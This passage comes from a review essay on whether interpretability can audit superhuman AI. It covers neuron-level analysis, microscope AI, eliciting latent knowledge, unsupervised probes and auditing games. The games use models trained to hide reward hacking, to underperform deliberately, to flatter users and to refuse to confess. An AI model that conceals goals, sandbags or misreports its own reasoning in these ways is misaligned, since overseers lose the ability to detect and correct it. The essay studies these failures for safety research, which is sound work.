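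Michaud and colleagues think MIPS could discover entirely new algorithms because it doesn't learn from human code. But they wrote the tasks themselves, mostly based on procedures any programmer knows, so the benchmark gave MIPS little chance to discover anything new.

### Networks built to be readable

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, designed a network to be readable. An ordinary transformer mixes many quantities together in its activations, so it is hard to tell what any one number represents. Their Discrete Transformer keeps a list of separate variables at each position, and each layer adds new variables without changing the old ones. Each attention head can only copy one value from one position. Small blocks of neurons do the arithmetic, and each block normally takes two variables and returns one. The output is a weighted sum of all the variables.

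Choosing a single variable is all-or-nothing, but training works by small adjustments. The network therefore starts with blends of the possible choices, and training gradually pushes each blend towards one of them.

After training, software checks whether each attention head copies either the value a fixed number of places back or the largest or smallest value in a recent window. It uses symbolic regression to fit a formula to each block of neurons. Then it works backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its definition and leaving out variables with negligible weight.

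In one task, the network had to report whether exactly one of the last two bits was 1. If x is the current bit and p the previous one, a block of neurons computed

v = 3.57(x − 0.41)(p − 0.41) − 0.61,

and the output was −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p. Multiplying this out and rounding gives x + p − 2xp, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. The program for binary addition was 99 per cent accurate, but the one for a particle in a magnetic field was right only 2 per cent of the time. The method also worked on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, where MIPS can't be used. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes.

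The researchers could also push a network towards a different algorithm by restricting the information it could use. A network simulating a spring normally learned the rule yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ, where y is the output and x the input. When they hid the two most recent outputs, it learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁. The two rules are equivalent, and the second can be derived by applying the first to yₜ₋₁ and substituting the result. On a problem that people understand less well, the same method might produce an alternative that is harder to derive.

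The networks in the main experiments had only one or two layers and read lists of ten items. Longer lists may require more layers to combine information from many positions. The software also recognises only patterns that people have specified, so automation hasn't removed the bias towards familiar procedures. For two further tasks, looking up a value by its key and computing a running average, the researchers had to add new attention patterns to the software.

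A program extracted from a network trained to be readable may be a good algorithm, but it doesn't reveal how an existing model works. To learn AlphaZero's concepts this way, someone would first have to train a readable network to play as well as AlphaZero.

### A recipe that still needs people

Levine, van Dijk and Kay still extracted their algorithms by hand in *AutoHebb* (October 2026). They studied networks that adjust some of their own weights while performing a task. In one task, a network chose between neighbours in a hidden ranking of eight items, such as A and B or B and C, and was told only whether each choice was right. It then had to choose between items it had never seen together, such as B and E.

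Their recipe has four steps:

1. Retrain the network in simpler and simpler forms to find the simplest one that still performs the task.
2. Record how its activations and learning signals respond to the items, choices and feedback.
3. Replace irregular parts with idealised ones, and check that the network still works.
4. Write out the idealised network's algebra and simplify it into an explicit algorithm.

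For the ranking task, Levine and colleagues found that the network gives each item a score and chooses the higher-scoring item. In the idealised version, it changes scores only after a mistake, by an amount proportional to the difference between the two scores. Suppose A should rank above B, but A's score is 2 and B's is 5. At the learning rate they analysed most closely, the correction raises A to 5 and lowers B to 2. The algorithm is clear but not very new, because the network is essentially a perceptron, a simple type of neural network from the 1950s.

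A computer could do the retraining, much as MIPS searches for a small network, but deciding what to idealise takes judgement. The simplest network may also use a different method from larger ones. The researchers analysed only networks with a single learning signal, which averaged 90.4 per cent on the ranking task, compared with 98.6 per cent for the version with two signals.

### Can people read the neurons of a large model?

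Nobody has reduced a large language model to a table of states or a short set of formulas. Researchers have instead tried to describe the parts of these models, and for several years most thought single neurons were the wrong parts to describe.

The older view is that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The activations of 1,000 neurons can have only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could use these to store more concepts than it has neurons, as long as few concepts are active at once. Researchers call this superposition, and it is the main reason they train sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

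The evidence for this view included a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata also recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14 for how easy they were to interpret, and the median neuron scored 0. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list two further objections: the way a model represents a concept seems to change between layers, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

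Cammarata helped to find some of this evidence and now thinks researchers misread it. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), he argues that the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. He thinks neurons mostly grow from one use into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single function.

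*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports Goodfire's tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each word or piece of a word to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. A separate model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy when the comparison passages were random text. Replacing a switched-off neuron's activity with the activity predicted from its description repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.

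These tests show that agents can do much of the describing. But random text is an easy comparison, because a description like "Colorado" rules out nearly every random passage. The predictions also work best for strong activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives agents separate roles, such as proposing explanations and separating a neuron's mixed meanings, and predicts activity better than methods that write a single summary in one pass.

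Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. In *Part 2*, they report that neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also supports analysing neurons, since it found that they are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders.

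Others think the case is much weaker. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss in 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent of active neurons also leaves out an expert that processes every token. Including that expert raises the figure to about 18 per cent under the same rule.

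testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that the field hoped to anticipate what models do in unexpected situations, so it matters which texts researchers test. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides. She expects superposition in the activations that pass between layers but not in the neurons themselves, where it would cause too much interference. Newsroom America also quotes two sceptics: Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models.

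### From parts to a procedure

Even if Goodfire is right about neurons, a list describing every neuron would not be an algorithm, because no one could run it as a program. Someone who read the list would know what each neuron responds to, but might still not understand how the neurons together produce an answer. Reading about the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for one token would also take 33 days nonstop, at ten seconds per description.

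The Pizza shows how large this gap can be even in a far smaller network. Each neuron has a single angle that describes it well, but Yip and colleagues could explain the doubling step only by working out how all the angles fit together. Agents that study neurons one at a time could describe each one correctly and still miss that relationship. Good descriptions would still help, because researchers could use them to choose which quantities to try to relate to one another.

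### Models as teachers

When physicists can't understand a solution, Krenn thinks that tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break it into manageable parts, according to Newsroom America. In 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed a more general approach called agentic interpretability. A language model would explain what it has learned through conversation, adapting its explanations to what the person already understands. The measure of success would be how well the person understands the model afterwards.

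The model may need words that don't exist yet, and Hewitt and colleagues propose creating them by adding a word to the model's vocabulary and training only that word's embedding. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied. People already had both concepts, so the experiments show that a new word can convey a human concept to a model. Nobody seems to have shown that a new word can also convey a model's concept to people who didn't already have it.

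One objection is that a model may unintentionally mislead the people it teaches. When Anthropic researchers asked a Claude model in 2025 how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the one. But its activations showed that one path had approximated the sum while another computed the last digit. A student who relied on the explanation would not have learned the model's method, although the one it described also works.

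A deceptive model would be more dangerous as a teacher, because knowing what a student believes would also help it choose a convincing falsehood. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach gives up some completeness to allow conversation, and that it is less suited to high-stakes safety work when a model may be deceptive. The approach is also hard to evaluate, because each student's replies shape the explanation they receive. A method of calculation is the safest thing to learn from such a teacher, because people can check it without trusting the model.

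## What does the record imply for auditing superhuman systems?

An auditor has to establish whether a system has dangerous goals, knowledge or behaviour, so unlike someone who only wants to learn a method of calculation, the auditor can't look only at the parts that are easy to check. This is especially hard with superhuman systems, which may act on concepts that no person has. An auditor who recognises only familiar concepts could examine them all, find nothing wrong, and still miss what the system does with the others.

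Suppose a network ranks possible drugs, and an auditor finds directions in its activations for toxicity, cost and solubility. Together these explain 90 per cent of the variation in the rankings. One more direction, which nobody can name, explains most of the rest. It might track a property that makes drugs work, or a quirk of the laboratory tests that makes useless compounds look good. The auditor's account of the familiar concepts is correct in both cases.

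### Detecting, understanding and predicting

The auditor has three jobs here. Detection means establishing that the unnamed direction exists and affects the rankings. Understanding means working out what it represents. Prediction means saying in advance which compounds the network will choose because of it, including in situations nobody has tested.

An auditor can succeed at one of these and fail at another. A second network could learn to predict the rankings without helping anyone understand the reasons for them. Haque and colleagues had the opposite problem with their antibody model, because they often knew what a feature matched but couldn't predict what strengthening it would do.

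The evidence best supports detection, since researchers regularly find structure in a network that their explanations don't cover, such as most of the patterns in AlphaZero's later layers. This structure could be new to people, but it could also be noise or a familiar concept that the network stores in an unexpected way. Schut and colleagues used a novelty score to try to tell the difference, but the score was biased towards AlphaZero's own games. Nobody can yet show that such a search has found everything, and it will miss a feature that becomes active only in situations the auditor didn't sample.

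Most of the networks that researchers have managed to understand perform tasks people could already do, such as modular addition, permutations and least squares. For concepts that people may have lacked, the main evidence comes from four grandmasters studying thirteen chess concepts.

That study tested prediction more directly than understanding, because it scored the players on whether they chose AlphaZero's move. Even after studying AlphaZero's solutions, they chose the same move in fewer than half of the new positions. That is far better than chance, and the players were looking for the best move rather than trying to guess AlphaZero's. Still, an auditor who could predict a dangerous system's choices less than half the time would offer little protection.

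### Microscope AI

If people could learn what a powerful system knows, they might not need to let it act. Chris Olah suggested using networks this way, as instruments for studying the world, and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger set out the idea in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). Nick Cammarata named it "microscope AI". In Hubinger's example, people would look inside Google Translate to find out what it has learned about languages, rather than use it to translate.

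In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger describes a two-step proposal. Developers first train a model to predict some data, while using interpretability tools to verify that it isn't performing any optimisation (searching for the best way to achieve an objective). Then they use the tools to find out what the model has learned, and people use that knowledge to make decisions. The knot research came close to the second step, since mathematicians found a theorem with the help of a network that only made predictions.

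The first step checks for optimisation because a system that optimises might have goals of its own and hide them. But Hubinger doubts that optimisation can be cleanly separated from prediction. A model that can tell people which action would be best for someone in a given situation has to compare actions somehow. Later research strengthens this objection. Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers only to predict sequences, and the transformers appeared to do it by gradient steps, which are a form of optimisation. A strict check would reject those networks although they seem harmless. A more useful check would have to distinguish harmless optimisation from dangerous optimisation, so people would need to understand the optimisation as well as detect it. The check would also have to work before the model could deceive the people running it.

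The second step could take a great deal of work. Olah compares it to turning a compiled program back into readable code, and thinks the result would be faithful and understandable but perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. In 2020, Hubinger expected training powerful predictors to be affordable but was less sure that extracting what they had learned would be. AI agents have since made it easier to describe neurons, but those descriptions don't yet give people a procedure to follow.

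An incomplete extraction can still be useful. If people understand a tenth of what a model has learned about proteins, they can use that tenth, and the rest does no direct harm because the model never acts. Partial understanding can therefore be enough for the second step, but not for the first, where developers have to establish that no part of the model is a dangerous optimiser. They can't do that by examining only a tenth of it.

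Even if microscopes worked, they might lose out to agents, which act directly instead of waiting for people to learn something. Olah largely agrees that microscopes are unlikely to be competitive. Hubinger replies that some valuable work, such as running a company or directing research, depends on a small number of very good decisions, so involving a human is only a small disadvantage. Some customers might pay more to deal with a person. People could also use what they learn to build other systems safely, and a group of developers with a long lead could use microscopes for some time without being overtaken. None of these arguments makes microscopes competitive for controlling a robot or making thousands of small decisions a day. Developers are moving towards agents. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes growing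 use of AI agents that work through long tasks with increasing autonomy.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

An auditor who can't extract everything a system knows could instead ask it about particular dangers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a system to answer such questions honestly.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to good-looking videos. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the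 predictor must in some sense represent the tampering.

One remedy is to add a "reporter", a component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers can train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms, while a human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

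| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

If the training examples resemble only the first two rows, they give no reason to prefer the direct translator. Adding examples of tampering helps only if people can recognise the tampering. Otherwise they will label those examples wrongly, which makes the problem worse because the human simulator reproduces people's mistakes and so fits the training data better than the direct translator does.

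Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that training would naturally produce an honest reporter, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method that could plausibly fail, for example by producing a human simulator instead. They also consider adding more cameras and sensors, but don't want people's safety to depend on installing them faster than a powerful AI can find ways around them.

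The example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that both the predictor and people reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilities connecting them. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" accepts that real networks are messier but finds no reason to think this would make honest reporters easier to train.

The auditor's question in this example uses only familiar concepts, since people know what a missing diamond is even if they can't follow how the thief got it out. An honest reporter would therefore let auditors recognise a bad outcome without understanding the plan behind it, which would remove much of the difficulty with machine-only knowledge. But it would answer only the questions people thought to ask. If an auditor in the drug example asked whether a compound was likely to work, a human simulator would answer yes whenever the laboratory results would convince a scientist,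 even if the network had represented the flaw in the tests.

### Can unsupervised methods escape this?

The human simulator is a risk because people supply the training answers, so one response is to look for knowledge in a network without using any answers. Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do this, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records a language model's activations for both. A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the first and p⁻ for the second. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

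[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small when the probe is confident. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to both would score 0.25, and one that gave 1 and 0 would score 0, the best possible score.

The method assumes that few things in a network besides knowledge behave this consistently. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can score just as well. Suppose half the questions contain the word "banana". A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for those questions, and the reverse for the others, scores a perfect zero on every question without detecting whether anything about cats is true. A probe for what people would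 believe can also score perfectly, because someone who thinks the diamond is in the vault doesn't also think it is gone.

The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so the researchers also tested which probes training produces. They used CCS on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

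Another test was closer to the human simulator. The researchers told the model that Alice was an expert on reviews, then added a sentence giving her randomly chosen opinion. The probes learned to predict her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a third test, on sorting texts by topic, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, but almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion about the texts those views applied to.

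The activations still contained information about the reviews, but the methods picked up whatever was most prominent. Using the direction in which the activations varied most gave similar results to CCS, so the consistency rule may have contributed little to CCS's earlier success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adjusts the activations before training the probe, to reduce the influence of prominent but irrelevant features. That can help with distractions like "Banana", but it doesn't show whether the remaining feature is the model's knowledge or its representation of somebody's opinion.

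Unsupervised methods can be trained without human answers, but researchers still need a way to identify what these methods find. The method for extracting chess concepts has the same problem, which is why it relied so heavily on filters. These methods are better suited to detecting that something is there than to establishing what it is.

### Audits with planted secrets

Researchers can measure how well auditing works by hiding something in a network and asking other people to find it. Olah's group at OpenAI played an early version of this game. One researcher might alter an image classifier to label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another would have to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes.

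Anthropic ran a harder version in 2025 with a language model that it had trained to conceal an objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered it. In another 2025 game, auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

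Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent investigate 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They had also trained the models not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

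With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the model's internals. It had a second AI write many opening passages for the model to continue as plain text rather than as a conversation. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with them than with conversation alone.

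In some cases the internals did help. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by talking to it. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed that features for AI governance were active, the agent succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the tools that didn't use the internals.

In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the answers to the test cases into its code. The autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent didn't understand it and asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that finding evidence is easier than coming up with the right explanation for it.

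The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably do better. The researchers also warn that planting a behaviour by narrow training may leave unusually clear traces. More importantly for superhuman systems, a person can describe each of the 14 behaviours in a sentence. The tests measure how well auditors find familiar behaviours that a model hides, and there seems to be no comparable test for behaviour that depends on a concept the auditors lack.

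### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

In one well-known case, researchers found a serious and unexpected flaw in a superhuman system that they had not planted. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat the Go program KataGo. The programs won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by getting it to make serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

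The same method worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and consistently beat the programs without a computer's help. KataGo remained vulnerable even after it was trained to defend against the method.

People easily understood this weakness once they had seen it, but ordinary play had not made it obvious. Researchers found it by training opponents to search for weaknesses, not by reading KataGo's weights. An auditor who looked inside KataGo only for concepts that people lack might also have missed it, because KataGo seems to misjudge something experts can judge correctly.

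Searching for failures worked well in Go because a loss shows that something went wrong, even if nobody yet knows why. The vault has no such reliable signal, because a theft hidden by a faked picture looks the same as a safe diamond. So training opponents is a good way to find dangerous behaviour whose results people can recognise, but it doesn't solve the problem Christiano and colleagues describe.

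### What successful extractions leave out

An optimist can point out that grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero's concepts, and that human experts quickly learned to exploit KataGo's weakness. Auditors also need to find only a system's dangerous ideas, not understand the thousands of unfamiliar but harmless ones it may have about proteins or chess. People are already familiar with the harms they most want to prevent, such as theft, deception and death, even when a system would cause them in unfamiliar ways.

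Auditors have to decide which unfamiliar concepts are dangerous before they understand them. In the drug example, the unnamed direction could be a valuable discovery or a serious flaw, and the auditor couldn't tell which from its size or position in the activations. The auditor could find out by testing the drugs, but then the audit would depend on the tests and not on the network's internals.

A pessimist would add that the successes are small, and that researchers could usually check them against answers they already knew, such as how addition works or which forces acted on their simulated particles. An auditor of a superhuman system has no such answers to check against.

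The chess concepts were also selected for being teachable, which limits what an auditor can conclude from them. Only 24 of every thousand candidates passed the teachability filter. Suppose that two systems each have a thousand unfamiliar concepts, ten of which contribute to dangerous behaviour, and that people could learn all ten in one system but none in the other. If researchers keep only the 24 most teachable concepts from each system and experts learn most of those, the two studies will look equally successful, because neither tests whether people can learn the other 976.

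People might still be able to learn the chess concepts that failed the filter, since many may have failed for reasons unrelated to whether people can learn them. The filter was a sensible way to find good teaching material, but it gives no estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. To estimate that, researchers would have to teach people a random sample of all the concepts, including those that failed the filter.

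Audits can also create a selection effect. Suppose a developer's systems have 60 dangerous behaviours, 50 of which depend on familiar concepts and ten on unfamiliar ones. An audit finds 80 per cent of the familiar behaviours and 10 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, and the developer removes everything it finds. That leaves ten familiar and nine unfamiliar behaviours, so the unfamiliar share rises from 17 to 47 per cent. The systems are safer, but the remaining problems are, on average, harder for the same auditors to find.

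In 2019, Olah had noticed that better image models often had clearer concepts, and he thought this would continue until models reached about human level. He guessed that beyond that point their concepts would remain clear but become increasingly "alien". If he is right, success with today's models could make auditors too confident about stronger ones. Hubinger thinks interpretability might not decline if AI systems helped people interpret the concepts, but auditors would then need a reason to trust those systems too.

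### Assessments from 2026

Specialists still disagree about the extent and impact of non-human concepts, according to *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts for the AI Security Institute. The paper describes methods that examine a model's internals as a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for the loss of other kinds of oversight. Developers have started to use simple probes in some products, while more advanced methods remain experimental.

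Taylor, writing only in a personal capacity, is fairly positive about auditing current models. Auditors can usually find a planted goal that a model is aware of, either from its internals or by writing the start of a confession and having the model continue it. Goals that a model can't report are much harder to find. Auditors can't assume that a superhuman system will be able to report its unfamiliar concepts, especially if no human words exist for them.

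The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November, examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer. It concludes that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the most important failures that other tests handle badly. It also lists false confidence from a partial or incorrect explanation as a risk, and treats interpretability as one method among many. UK AISI reported in December that models' visible reasoning is becoming less informative as they solve harder problems without writing out the steps, so the need for methods that work on internals is growing.

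Researchers could make progress by testing interpretability on systems that are already superhuman at something harmless. A research agenda from UK AISI suggests superhuman chess programs and biological models, because they may contain the kind of alien concepts that future general systems will have. KataGo would be another good choice. Researchers who hadn't seen the attacks that beat it could try to predict from its weights where it would blunder, then play a few games to check.
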